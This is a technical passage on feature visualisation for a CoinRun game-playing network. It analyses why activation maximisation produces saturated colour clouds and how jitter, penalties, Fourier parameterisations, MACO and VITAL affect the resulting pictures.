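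The CoinRun network's first-layer visualisations were about as good as GoogLeNet's. Jitter may have smoothed away some leftover noise, but the images don't suggest that the first layer is mostly random. The problem more likely lies in the next layers. A filter in layer 2a takes 400 inputs (5 by 5 positions in 16 channels) and a filter in 2b takes 800, and many combinations of these activations may never occur when all the training data comes from one game.

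An extreme case would be a first-layer channel that stays at zero on every training frame. Each filter in 2a has 25 weights on this channel, and without a weight penalty they would all keep their random initial values, as in the linear example. If the search then finds colours that activate the channel, those weights begin to affect the filters' outputs. One can easily check for channels that are zero on real frames but active on the synthesised picture.

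### Measuring the distance from the data

The principal components of training patches also give a way to test whether a picture has left the data. One cuts perhaps 100,000 random patches from a few thousand frames, each the size of a first-layer filter, and computes their mean $\mu$, their components $u_i$ and the standard deviation $s_i$ along each. One then keeps the $r$ strongest components, enough to hold 99.9% of the variance. For a patch $p$ of the synthesised picture, the share that lies outside them is

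$$\rho(p) = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{r} \big(u_i \cdot (p-\mu)\big)^2}{\lVert p-\mu \rVert^2}.$$

The average of $\rho$ over the picture needs two reference values for comparison. The low one comes from real frames not used to compute the components. The high one comes from white noise and is roughly $(147-r)/147$ for patches of 147 numbers. If $r$ is close to 147, the patches span nearly all of their space and $\rho$ is not very informative.

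A picture can have a low $\rho$ and still be far from the data. A plain patch of any colour is a mixture of all-red, all-green and all-blue patches, and in most images these lie within the strongest components. The CoinRun clouds are smooth, so they would probably have a low $\rho$ too. It therefore helps to also compute $u_i \cdot (p-\mu)/s_i$, the number of standard deviations the patch lies from the mean along each component. A value of 20 means that the search has pushed a familiar pattern far beyond its usual strength. The same two measurements work on the inputs to later layers, with 400 or 800 activations in place of 147 pixel values. If the argument about layers 2a and 2b is right, the clouds should look much stranger there than in the pixels.

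The weights need a separate check. Following Chowers and Weiss, one averages $(w_k \cdot u_i)^2$ over all the filters $w_k$ in a layer for each component $u_i$, before and after training. Random initial weights give a roughly flat profile across the components, so the check works even if the initial weights weren't saved. If the trained profile is still at that level for the weakest components, the weights there are probably left over from initialisation. If it is well above that level, training has amplified rare patterns, and smaller initial weights would not help.

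Another test is to train a second network and compare its gradients with the first's. Melamed and Caruana showed that, under assumptions like those of the theorem, the off-data gradients of two networks with different random starts are almost unrelated. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, is of order $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the number of off-data directions, or about 0.01 for 12,000 directions. On film reviews, they selected words whose gradients agreed across several networks. These words, such as "poor story", made better sense than those with the largest gradients. For a game, one would compare the gradients of the networks' value functions on the same real frames. Hidden units are harder to compare, because channel 5 in one network has no set counterpart in the other. Low agreement is also ambiguous, since the two networks may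 have learned different shortcuts.

Finally, one can split the gradient on a real frame into a part within the strongest components and a part outside them. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas and Bordt, 2023) showed that if a model is less sensitive to changes that leave the data than to changes within them, its gradients lie close to the data. The paper uses this to explain why people can often make sense of the gradients of robust networks, which are hard to fool with small changes to the input. The ratio of the gradient's two parts is therefore worth recording before and after trying a remedy.

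## Where the extremal colours come from

Leftover weights and shortcuts would explain why a unit responds to images unlike any game frame, but not why the search ends in clouds of pure magenta or black rather than in static. The CoinRun team left open the question of which property of the optimisation produces these clouds, and no published work appears to have answered it.

The extremal colours tended to appear towards the middle of the picture, and the penalty on first-layer activations shrank that region without making the picture clearer. Both observations need explaining. For layer 2b, the search also shifted the image by up to 8 pixels between steps.

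The simplest explanation is derived from the bounds on the pixel values. It is not an established finding, and nobody seems to have tested it on the CoinRun network.

### Corners of the colour cube

Suppose a unit is nearly linear in the pixels, so that $f(x) \approx b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, and the search keeps every $x_j$ between 0 and 1. The search then drives each $x_j$ to 1 if $w_j$ is positive and to 0 if it is negative. The possible red, green and blue values of one pixel form a cube, and the best colour is always at one of its eight corners, which are the extremal colours.

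If a pixel has weights of 0.2 for red, -0.05 for green and 0.1 for blue, its best colour is (1, 0, 1), which is magenta. A green weight of -0.0005 would give the same magenta, because only the sign of each weight matters when the search limits each value separately. If the search limited the norm of the whole image instead, as Erhan and colleagues did, the pixel's values would keep the proportions of its weights, 4 to -1 to 2.

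Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did the same calculation to find the most damaging change to an image when no value may change by more than $\epsilon$. For a linear model, that change is $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Adding this to a mid-grey image with $\epsilon = 0.5$ gives the corner image. One of their examples shows how much information is lost by keeping only the signs. A linear classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, so its weights held useful information, but a person would not readily connect a picture of their signs with 3s and 7s.

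A sigmoid image ends up with nearly the same colours, because the factor $x_j(1-x_j)$ slows a pixel near its bounds but never changes the sign of its gradient. With plain gradient steps of size 1 from mid-grey, the example pixel reaches about (0.95, 0.21, 0.89) after 125 steps. After 2,560 steps, the length of the 2017 run, it reaches about (0.998, 0.008, 0.996), which looks the same as magenta on a screen.

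Searching over decorrelated colours would not help a linear unit either. *Feature Visualization* explains that such a change of variables alters the path and speed of the search but not the location of the optima.

### Units that are not linear

There is good evidence against a literal reading of Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that ReLU networks are designed to behave in very linear ways so that they are easier to train. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of the input space. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) took networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, and computed where a straight line from a real image to an adversarial version of it passes from one region to the next. The lines crossed many regions, and the gradient along them differed from the gradient at the real image by more than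 250% on average. A search that starts from noise and ends at the bounds covers a much longer distance, so a deep unit is unlikely to stay close to linear throughout.

Fortunately, the corner argument needs much less than linearity. When a clamped search has converged, any value whose gradient is positive must be at 1 and any value whose gradient is negative must be at 0. A value can rest in between only if its gradient is zero or changes sign there. In a ReLU network, that usually means a crease between two linear regions where the response turns from rising to falling. The function

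$$f(x) = x - 2\max(0,\; x - 0.4)$$

has such a crease. It rises until $x = 0.4$ and then falls, so the search stops at a moderate value.

ReLU and the L2 pooling after layer 1a only bend the response upwards, and a function that bends only upwards has its maximum at one end of an interval. Bending the response downwards requires a negative weight in a later layer, like the $-2$ in the example.

This suggests a link between extremal colours and narrow data, though the link is a conjecture. Suppose coins are the yellowest objects in a game. The training data then contains nothing yellower than a coin, so nothing in training pushes the coin unit to form a crease beyond the coin's own yellow. The search can continue to pure yellow while the unit's response keeps rising. Photographs contain many more colours, so a classifier trained on them has more chances to learn that an object's colour can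 be too strong.

Photograph classifiers can also produce extremal colours. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), by Mahendran and Vedaldi, reports that pixels in reconstructions (images built to reproduce the activations of a given photograph) tended to saturate when a hard limit was the only constraint on their intensity. For activation maximisation, they considered intensity limits even more important in networks without normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. Without these layers, increasing the range of pixel values raises the activations by the same amount. The CoinRun network has no normalisation layers.

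Saturation alone therefore can't explain the difference between CoinRun and the photograph classifiers. A picture made only of extremal colours can still show a clear shape, as a black-and-white drawing does. The clouds show no shape, and the cause must be the signs of the gradient, which pushes neighbouring pixels in the same direction over broad areas.

### Why the middle saturates first

The CoinRun searches maximised a central neuron, so its receptive field lay in the middle of the image. Pixels near the centre of that field usually receive the largest gradients because they can affect the neuron through more paths in the network.

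Along one dimension, the outermost of the 24 pixels has a single route to a neuron in layer 2b, through one position in each layer, while each of the two central pixels has 29. In two dimensions these counts are squared, so a corner pixel has 1 route and a central pixel has $29^2 = 841$.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that, in a stack of convolutions with independent random weights, the variance of a pixel's gradient is proportional to its number of routes. If the L2 pooling behaves roughly like averaging, a central pixel in the 2b field would typically receive a gradient $\sqrt{841} = 29$ times as large as a corner pixel's. With many layers, the fall-off from the centre approaches a Gaussian curve. ReLU changes this little under some simplifying assumptions, and their experiments with random networks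 gave nearly Gaussian shapes. They also found that the region of strong influence grows during training, so the contrast may be smaller than 29 to 1 in a trained network.

Under plain gradient ascent with a clamp, a pixel with 29 times the gradient of another reaches its bound 29 times sooner. If a run stops before the outer pixels reach their bounds, extremal colours fill the middle and fade towards the edges, as in the CoinRun pictures. Adam would reduce this difference between pixels less if the variables were Fourier coefficients instead of pixel values, because each coefficient changes the whole picture.

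Jitter strengthens the effect. A shift of up to 8 pixels can move an outer pixel out of the 24-pixel receptive field, so it receives no gradient on that step, while a central pixel always stays inside.

### Why the colours form clouds

Jitter also averages the gradient over neighbouring positions, so neighbouring pixels tend to get pushes of the same sign and end up at the same corner. L2 pooling also spreads the gradient over each window. This averaging can make independent leftover weights produce smooth patches instead of static.

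A unit with positive weights for the left half of its field and negative weights for the right half would behave differently. Its corner image is white on the left and black on the right. Shifts of up to 8 pixels blur the edge between the halves but do not remove it, because each half is 12 pixels wide. Weights that alternate from one pixel to the next mostly cancel under the same shifts. So if a CoinRun unit recognises a saw by a few pixels of contrasting colour, heavy jitter could erase the pattern the picture is supposed to show.

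The CoinRun team also tried smaller jitter and saw no noticeable improvement, so jitter is unlikely to be the full explanation. Perhaps the units have few strongly opposed weights to begin with. Such and colleagues noted that the edge detectors in their Atari networks were never as crisp as those in photograph classifiers, and suggested that the games lack the visual complexity of natural images. This is consistent with that explanation, but the CoinRun network's first-layer pictures were comparable to GoogLeNet's. If that network lacks opposed weights, they are more likely to be missing from the later layers, which combine the first-layer filters.

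### What a penalty on strong colours does

Several researchers have treated extreme pixel values as a nuisance to suppress. The survey *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018) describes L2 decay, which shrinks pixel values during the search, as a way to keep a few extreme values from dominating the picture.

Suppose the search maximises $w \cdot x - k\,\lVert x - 0.5 \rVert^2$, so that a colour loses score in proportion to its squared distance from mid-grey. Setting the derivative to zero gives

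$$x_j = 0.5 + \frac{w_j}{2k},$$

or the nearest bound if this lies outside the range from 0 to 1. For the weights (0.2, -0.05, 0.1):

| Strength $k$ | Best colour (red, green, blue) | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | (1, 0, 1) | Magenta |
| 0.1 | (1, 0.25, 1) | Lighter magenta |
| 0.2 | (1, 0.375, 0.75) | Strong pink |
| 0.4 | (0.75, 0.4375, 0.625) | Dull pink |

The colour fades, and the picture becomes a pale copy of the weights. It shows their relative sizes, which the corner image had lost, but contains nothing that was not already in the weights. If the weights are mostly left over from initialisation, the picture is no easier to read.

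The same formula accounts for the shrinking region. A pixel stays at a corner only while all three of its weights are at least $k$ in size. If the typical weight falls off from the centre as a Gaussian curve with peak $w_0$ and width $s$, the extremal region ends at a radius of about

$$r = s\sqrt{2\ln(w_0/k)}.$$

For random weights, the routes in layer 2b give $s \approx 6.4$ pixels. Raising $k$ from $w_0/5$ to $w_0/2$ would then reduce the radius from about 11.5 to 7.5 pixels, which is the effect the CoinRun team saw.

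The parallel is loose because their penalty acted on first-layer activations, not pixel colours. Each pixel away from the border feeds 784 first-layer neurons (49 positions in 16 channels), so the penalty pulls it towards whatever activates those neurons least, which need not be grey. A filter that detects only edges does not respond inside a flat patch of colour, so a penalty on such filters would act only on the patch's outline. Since the region did shrink, some first-layer filters probably respond to flat colour as well.

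Even so, if saturation had been hiding a clear pattern, weakening it at several strengths should have revealed some of that pattern. None appeared, so the extremal colours are more likely a symptom of the failure than its cause. Similarly, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune write in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) that, on photograph classifiers, an earlier method suppressed extreme colours effectively but did not make the overall distribution of colours more realistic.

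### Testing the explanation

The most direct test is to predict the cloud from a single gradient. One averages the unit's gradient at a mid-grey image over the same random shifts that the search uses, then sets each value to 1 where the average is positive and 0 where it is negative. For a linear unit, this corner image should match the extremal part of the finished picture almost everywhere, compared with about half the values by chance. The gradient is best taken from the activation before the ReLU, because after the ReLU it would be zero if the unit is off at mid-grey.

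If the match is poor, one can measure linearity along the search path by saving about 50 images from the run and recording, for each, the share of pixel values whose gradient already has its final sign. The corner argument holds only if these signs settle early, but the gradient's size can change. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method can find every bend on a straight line between two images, and it often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units. But it requires a piecewise-linear network, and L2 pooling is not piecewise linear, so the CoinRun network would need closely spaced samples instead. Samples too far apart can miss changes in the network's output. On a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions, Sotoudeh and Thakur found a stretch of "strong left" advice that ordinary sampling had missed.

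Running the optimisation from several random starts tests whether the unit behaves linearly. A linear unit has one best corner, so every start should lead to the same colours in the same places. If one run ends in a magenta cloud and another in a green one, the unit has several maxima, and the colour of any single cloud means little.

To test whether the colours come from the game or from the initial weights, one can retrain the network on the same game from different random weights and compare units that respond to the same object in real frames. Colours that persist across runs were probably learned from the training data, while those that change probably come from what remains of the initial weights. Such and colleagues released networks whose only extremes are black and white, with at least three independent runs per game. For the algorithms they trained themselves, they also included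 a copy saved before any training. Running the search on that untrained copy is a useful control, because a cloud that also appears there does not come from the game.

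## Transformation robustness

Transformation robustness is the usual first remedy for a noisy visualisation. It shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each gradient step. A pattern that raises the activation only in one exact position gains on one step and loses on the next, while a pattern that still works after small changes builds up. This removes most of the noise on photograph classifiers, but in the CoinRun experiments neither larger nor smaller shifts improved the results.

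### The procedure

Let $T_\tau(x)$ be the image after a random transformation $\tau$. Instead of $f(x)$, the search maximises the average activation over transformed copies:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f(T_\tau(x))\big].$$

Mahendran and Vedaldi give this formula for shifts in *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images*. They don't compute the average itself. Each step draws one random shift and uses the gradient for that copy alone, and over hundreds of steps the draws approximate the average. With rotation and scaling included, one step looks like this:

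```
t = random shift, angle and scale
g = gradient in x of f(transform(x, t))
x = clamp(x + eta * g, 0, 1)
```

The gradient passes back through the transformation, so it reaches the right pixels of the original image. For a plain shift, this is the same as shifting the image, taking the gradient step and shifting the image back.

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, got better pictures by requiring the image to share some statistics of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. The random shift appears in the accompanying code, which Google Research announced the same year in *DeepDream*, and moves the image by up to 32 pixels by default. The notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, lists the shift as one of three simple tricks, along with normalising the step size and repeating the search at several image sizes.

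The 2017 recipe in *Feature Visualization* has more stages. Each step does the following:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees between -5 and 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

Much weaker settings can be enough. Olah and colleagues write that even a small amount of transformation seems to be very effective, and the code for their demonstration on one GoogLeNet channel sets the jitter to a single pixel.

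### What jitter removes

For a linear neuron, $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j$, one can calculate the effect of jitter exactly. The average over shifts is another linear neuron, whose weights are the average of the shifted copies of $w$. Jitter therefore blurs the weights. If the shifts are spread evenly from $-m$ to $m$ pixels, there are $n = 2m+1$ of them, and a wave in the weights that repeats every $L$ pixels is multiplied by

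$$K(L) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=-m}^{m}\cos\frac{2\pi s}{L} = \frac{\sin(n\pi/L)}{n\,\sin(\pi/L)}.$$

The table gives this factor as a percentage. A minus sign means that light and dark have changed places.

| Wavelength (pixels) | Shifts of -1 to 1 | Shifts of -2 to 2 | Shifts of -8 to 8 | Shifts of -16 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | -20 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 80 | 48 | 6 | 3 |
| 16 | 95 | 85 | -6 | 3 |
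| 32 | 99 | 96 | 60 | -3 |
| 64 | 100 | 99 | 89 | 62 |

With shifts of up to 8 pixels, a wave 64 pixels long keeps about 89% of its strength, but one 4 pixels long keeps only about 6%. The short wave would have to start out 15 times as strong to end up equal. If a pattern varies both horizontally and vertically, its strength is multiplied by one factor for each direction, so a checkerboard that repeats every 4 pixels both ways keeps only about 0.3%.

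For any wave longer than one pixel, the factor is zero when the number of shifts is a multiple of the wavelength. The checkerboard that a stride of 2 adds to the gradient repeats every two pixels, so two neighbouring positions are enough to cancel it. This helps explain why a little jitter works well. Mahendran and Vedaldi likewise credit jitter with counterbalancing the downsampling in a network's early layers.

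Shifting an image barely changes smooth, cloud-like patterns, and shifting, rotating or scaling a plain colour doesn't change it at all. The standard transformations therefore filter out static well, but they do nothing to stop a search from filling broad areas with magenta or black.

"Up to 8 pixels" can also mean different things in different programs. The 2015 code draws shifts in both directions, while Mahendran and Vedaldi use shifts from zero upwards. A range of 0 to 8 gives 9 positions instead of 17, and would keep 97% of the 64-pixel wave and 11% of the 4-pixel one. Anyone copying a setting should check which convention the code follows.

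### Single neurons and whole channels

The calculation applies to a single-neuron target. If the target is the sum of a whole channel, shifting the image mostly moves the channel's activations to other positions without changing their sum. Jitter then changes little, apart from effects at the edges of the image and slight differences in the network's response when a shift doesn't match its pooling grid. Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* have channel targets, which is one reason shifts as large as 16 pixels did not blur them away.

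Switching to channel targets makes things worse for a CoinRun user if the channel is nearly linear. As the filter slides across the image, every pixel away from the edges is multiplied by each of the filter's weights in turn, so all these pixels receive the same gradient, which is the sum of the weights for each colour. The best image is therefore a single plain colour. With a stride of 2, the gradient repeats every two pixels, but jitter blends this pattern into a plain colour too. Any shape in a channel's picture has to come from the ReLUs and other nonlinear steps.

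Nonlinear steps can also protect a single neuron's picture from jitter. If pooling or earlier training has made a neuron respond to a pattern anywhere within an 8-pixel range, jitter of that size erases little of the pattern. GoogLeNet's neurons gave structured pictures with the same 8-pixel jitter as CoinRun's, so this amount doesn't ruin the picture for every neuron. The damage depends on how far the pattern can move before the neuron stops responding.

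### Where transformations help

Transformation robustness suits networks trained on photographs because objects in photographs appear at many positions, distances and angles. A classifier trained on them has to recognise a dog that is slightly moved, turned or enlarged. Requiring the optimised image to keep activating the network after the same changes therefore removes patterns that rarely occur in photographs, while mostly preserving the patterns the network learned.

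Mahendran and Vedaldi made the most direct comparison. They maximised the "tree frog" output of AlexNet, an early photograph classifier, with and without jitter. The image made with jitter had larger and crisper structures. The comparison covers one output and was judged by eye, but it isolates the effect of jitter.

Later work usually combines transformations with other remedies. *SALVE* pads the image with 16 pixels of mid-grey, shifts it by up to 8 pixels, scales and rotates it at random, and crops it to 224 by 224 pixels. It also penalises large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels. For a feature associated with golf balls, circular shapes emerged from the noise first, followed by the dimpled texture. The network was fine-tuned on only ten classes of object after training on the whole of ImageNet, so the example can't show what happens when all the training data are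 narrow.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues likewise used transformations against high-frequency artefacts, which are a different fault from the smooth clouds of CoinRun's layer 2b.

### Eight pixels in a small network

To see how large an 8-pixel shift is for the CoinRun network, one can count the pixels that affect a neuron in layer 2b. Suppose neighbouring inputs to a layer lie $d$ image pixels apart, and each covers $r$ pixels. A filter $k$ inputs wide then covers

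$$r_{\text{new}} = r + (k-1)\,d.$$

If the convolutions have a stride of 1, the count goes as follows:

| Layer | Filter or window | Receptive field (pixels) | Distance between neighbouring outputs (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 7 by 7 | 1 + 6 × 1 = 7 | 1 |
| Pooling | 2 by 2 | 7 + 1 × 1 = 8 | 2 |
| 2a | 5 by 5 | 8 + 4 × 2 = 16 | 2 |
| 2b | 5 by 5 | 16 + 4 × 2 = 24 | 2 |

A shift of 8 pixels is a third of the width of this 24-pixel field, but only about a twentieth of the width of the field in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, which Mahendran and Vedaldi give as 163 pixels. In CoinRun, only the central 8 by 8 pixels, or 64 of the field's 576, stay inside the field at every shift. The picture also spreads over 40 by 40 pixels, because pixels just outside the original field fall inside it on some steps.

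When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed photographs from activations, they scaled their shifts to the network, setting the number of positions in each direction to about a quarter of the distance between neighbouring outputs. On AlexNet this gives no shift at the first layer and shifts of 0 to 7 pixels at the last ones. For layer 2b, a quarter of that distance is half a pixel, so the rule would give no jitter. The rule doesn't carry over directly to feature visualisation, because reconstruction has to match every activation in a layer, but it suggests that 8 pixels is a lot for such a shallow layer.

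A small example shows how jitter could hide a shortcut. Suppose one row of a linear neuron's field has a weight of 0.1 on each of its 24 pixels, and a shortcut adds 1, -2 and 1 to three neighbouring weights in the middle, so that the neuron responds to a dark pixel between two bright ones. Without jitter, a clamped search gives a white row with one black pixel. Shifts of up to one pixel give two black pixels with a white one between them, which misleadingly reverses the shortcut's pattern. Once the shifts reach five pixels, every averaged weight is positive and the whole row turns white, even though the shortcut's weights are still by far the largest.

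Real units in layer 2b aren't linear, so the example is only a rough guide to them.

### Why neither larger nor smaller jitter worked

Increasing the jitter can't remove the clouds, because jitter affects them less than any other pattern. Even shifts of up to 16 pixels leave 62% of a 64-pixel wave, while removing nearly all the detail that would distinguish a coin from a saw.

Reducing the jitter should bring back fine detail, so if jitter had been the only problem, some of the shortcuts should have appeared. The CoinRun team noticed no improvement, although they do not say which sizes they tried or whether they ever switched jitter off. One possible reason is that a few contrasting pixels don't look like a saw to a person, even if the network treats them as one. Another is that weights left over from initialisation also produce fine patterns, which return together with the shortcut. Jitter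 filters patterns by size, regardless of whether they occurred in training, so no setting can keep the learned pattern and remove leftovers of the same size.

Rotation and scaling cause a further problem in CoinRun, which draws its objects upright and at a fixed size. Training therefore gave the network no reason to respond to a tilted or enlarged saw. If a unit responds less to a tilted saw, rotation will lower the saw pattern's score in the search, but not the score of a round patch of colour, which looks the same at any angle.

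The 2017 angles and scales also have little geometric effect on an image this small. At the edge of a 24-pixel field, a 5-degree rotation moves a detail by about one pixel, and 5% scaling moves it by 0.6 pixels. At the edge of a 224-pixel photograph, the same changes move it by about 10 and 6 pixels. In a small frame, most of the effect comes from interpolation, which mixes neighbouring pixels to compute each new one and so blurs colours that the game keeps distinct. Rotation and scaling did not help Rupprecht and colleagues on Atari either.

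### Choosing the settings

The safest rule is to use only transformations that occur in the training data. In CoinRun the view follows the player, so scenery appears at many positions and small shifts are reasonable for a unit that detects coins or boxes. They are less reasonable for a unit that responds to the two squares in the top left corner that show the player's velocity, since those never move. Some CoinRun features respond to both an object and the velocity squares. Mirroring the frame would also be a mistake, because coins never appear in its left half. With a fixed camera, even a small shift of the whole frame may never have occurred in training. If the input is a stack of consecutive frames, as in the Atari networks, all of them need the same shift, or the jitter will look like movement.

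To measure how much jitter a neuron tolerates, one can take a real frame that activates it strongly, shift the frame by 1 to 8 pixels in each direction, and note the distance at which the activation has fallen by half. Jitter beyond that distance averages over positions where the neuron no longer responds to its preferred object. It is best to start without jitter and then try 1, 2 and 4 pixels, with the same starting noise and number of steps each time.

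The signs of a poor setting are fairly distinct:

- **Too little jitter:** The picture still contains static or a checkerboard. Shifting the finished picture by one pixel makes the activation collapse, although the neuron tolerates the same shift on real frames.
- **Too much jitter:** Edges that were visible at a lower setting blur or disappear, and the coloured area spreads well beyond the receptive field. The activation may also end up lower than on the best real frames, even though the search can use any image it likes.

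If the visualisation is a smooth cloud at every jitter setting, including zero, then jitter is not hiding the pattern, and adding more won't help.

One can also switch jitter off near the end of a run. Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed images with 300 steps of jitter, then 50 steps without it at a tenth of the learning rate. This slightly reduced the error but made no qualitative difference to the images. On a game-playing network, it takes little compute and is a way to check for small patterns that the jitter averaged out. Any detail that appears in those last steps could still be leftover noise, so it should count as a shortcut only if pasting it into a real frame also activates the unit.

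## Penalties and image parameterisations

Jitter filters patterns only by size, so smooth clouds survive it. Other constraints act on the image directly. With a penalty, the search maximises

$$f(x) - \lambda R(x),$$

where $R(x)$ measures how implausible the image is and $\lambda$ sets the strength. A parameterisation leaves the score alone and writes the image in different variables, such as Fourier coefficients. Researchers developed most of these constraints for photograph classifiers, and several contain constants measured on photographs. For a network trained on narrow data, those constants are the first thing to replace.

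### L2, total variation and blur

The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared pixel values, or of their squared distances from mid-grey. It weakens strong colours, but scrambling an image's pixels leaves the penalty unchanged, so it can't favour one shape over another.

Total variation does depend on the arrangement, because it adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. *SALVE* defines it as

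$$TV(x) = \sum \sqrt{v^2 + h^2},$$

where $v$ and $h$ are the differences between a pixel and its neighbours below and to the right, and the sum runs over all pixels and colours.

For a network trained on ImageNet, Cowsik, He and Gromov (2025), in *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures*, add up the squared differences without taking the root and multiply the sum by 0.01. The choice matters for games with hard-edged drawings, because the squared version favours soft gradients over edges. Along one row of pixels, a sharp edge from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty under either definition. The same change spread over 32 equal steps still adds 1 with the root, but only $32 \times (1/32)^2 = 1/32$ without it.

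Gaussian blur removes fine detail between steps. A blur of width $\sigma$ multiplies a wave that repeats every $L$ pixels by

$$K(L) = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/L^2}.$$

A single blur with $\sigma = 0.5$ pixels keeps 73% of the amplitude of a wave with a 4-pixel wavelength and 99.9% for a 64-pixel wavelength. If the gradient adds the same amount to both waves before every blur, then over many steps each wave's amplitude settles at a value proportional to $K/(1-K)$, where $K$ is the fraction one blur keeps. The long wave ends up about 300 times as strong as the short one.

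Blur and total variation also suppress real detail, including edges, as Fel, Boissin and colleagues point out in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023). They describe one alternative, a bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges. Both methods have a more basic problem with clouds like CoinRun's. A plain colour has no total variation and doesn't change when blurred, so blur and total variation favour the images the user wants to avoid. Neither method helped Rupprecht and colleagues on Atari.

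### Fourier images and decorrelated colours

A Fourier image is a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency, a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Cowsik and colleagues search over coefficients $\theta$ and compute the image as

$$x = \sigma\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(W A\,\theta)\big), \qquad W = \frac{1}{\max(\omega_x, \omega_y, 1/224)},$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, $\sigma$ the sigmoid, and $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$ the horizontal and vertical frequencies in cycles per pixel. $W$ gives slow waves more weight. The matrix $A$ mixes three colour variables into red, green and blue. The table gives each column of $A$ as a row:

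| Colour variable | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Red against blue | 0.09 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Green against magenta | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Equal steps in the three variables change brightness more than seven times as fast as the green-magenta contrast.

To see why this mainly changes the path, write the image as $x = M\theta$ and leave out the sigmoid. If $g$ is the gradient in the pixels, a step of size $\eta$ in $\theta$ changes the image by

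$$\Delta x = \eta\, M M^\top g.$$

When $M$ is invertible, this is zero only where $g$ is zero, so the search has the same stationary points as a pixel search. It can still finish at a different maximum, or stop before the slow-moving variables have converged. In a 64-pixel frame, the longest wave along an axis has 32 times the weight of the shortest. For the same gradient, it changes $32^2 = 1{,}024$ times as fast under plain gradient steps and roughly 32 times as fast under Adam. The search therefore builds smooth areas first, so an ordinary pixel search is a useful control when the resulting image is cloudy.

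Fel and colleagues found evidence that the effect on the optimisation path can wear off. When they used the 2017 Fourier method to maximise the class outputs of a vision transformer, the finished images had far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs. They did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG and LeNet.

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) parameterises the image as a sum of 23 images instead of using Fourier coefficients. These range from 8 by 8 to 448 by 448 pixels, and each is enlarged to full size before they are added. The search adjusts all of them at once, so the small ones can carry broad shapes and the large ones fine detail.

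### Fixed magnitudes: MACO

MACO, the method of Fel and colleagues, turns the parameterisation into a hard constraint. It fixes every wave's magnitude at the average over a set of natural images and searches only over the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\, f\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big), \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|.$$

Here $D$ is a collection of images such as ImageNet, and $\tau$ is a random crop with added uniform noise. Fixing the magnitude halves the number of variables and removes the penalty strength $\lambda$. Fel and colleagues chose to optimise phase because people recognise objects mainly by phase, not magnitude. Unlike a parameterisation that only changes the optimisation path, this constraint excludes most images.

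The MACO paper reports significantly better results than the 2017 Fourier method and a pixel-based method, but its scores apply only to class outputs. One score measures how closely a picture resembles real images of its class. Another, FID, measures how far the statistics of a set of pictures are from those of real images. A method that makes pictures more like photographs can do well on both without showing more accurately what a hidden unit responds to.

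MACO addresses an excess of high frequencies, which is almost the opposite of the CoinRun failure. It rules out a frame of one plain colour, because such a frame has no energy above frequency zero. But it doesn't guarantee sharp edges, which depend on many waves lining up. With random phases, a spectrum dominated by low frequencies gives a blotchy, cloud-like texture. Anyone using MACO on a game network should compare the finished picture with a few such random-phase images, because if they look the same, the search has found little.

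The constraint may also be too loose for a small receptive field. A 64 by 64 frame has about 2,048 free phases per colour, while the receptive field of a neuron in CoinRun's layer 2b covers only 576 pixels (24 by 24). The search can distribute the energy so that the whole frame has the right spectrum but the receptive field does not. Measuring the spectrum on 24 by 24 patches and limiting the search to a patch of that size would constrain the relevant pixels more directly.

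*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a variant that starts the search from a real image and keeps that image's magnitudes. On GoogLeNet, this gave slightly noisier and lower-contrast results than the ordinary Fourier method, and the paper suggests that MACO is "over-constrained" in this use.

### Matching real activations: VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces activation maximisation with a search for an image whose activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images. For a class output, the references are random images of the class. For a hidden unit, they are the patches that activate it most strongly, each from a different image.

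The comparison works by sorting. Suppose a channel has the values 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7 at four positions in the synthetic picture, and the values 0, 0, 0.2 and 1 in a real one. VITAL gives the highest real value to the position with the highest synthetic value, and so on down, which makes the targets 1, 0, 0.2 and 0. The loss is the mean squared difference:

$$\frac{0.1^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.7^2}{4} \approx 0.22.$$

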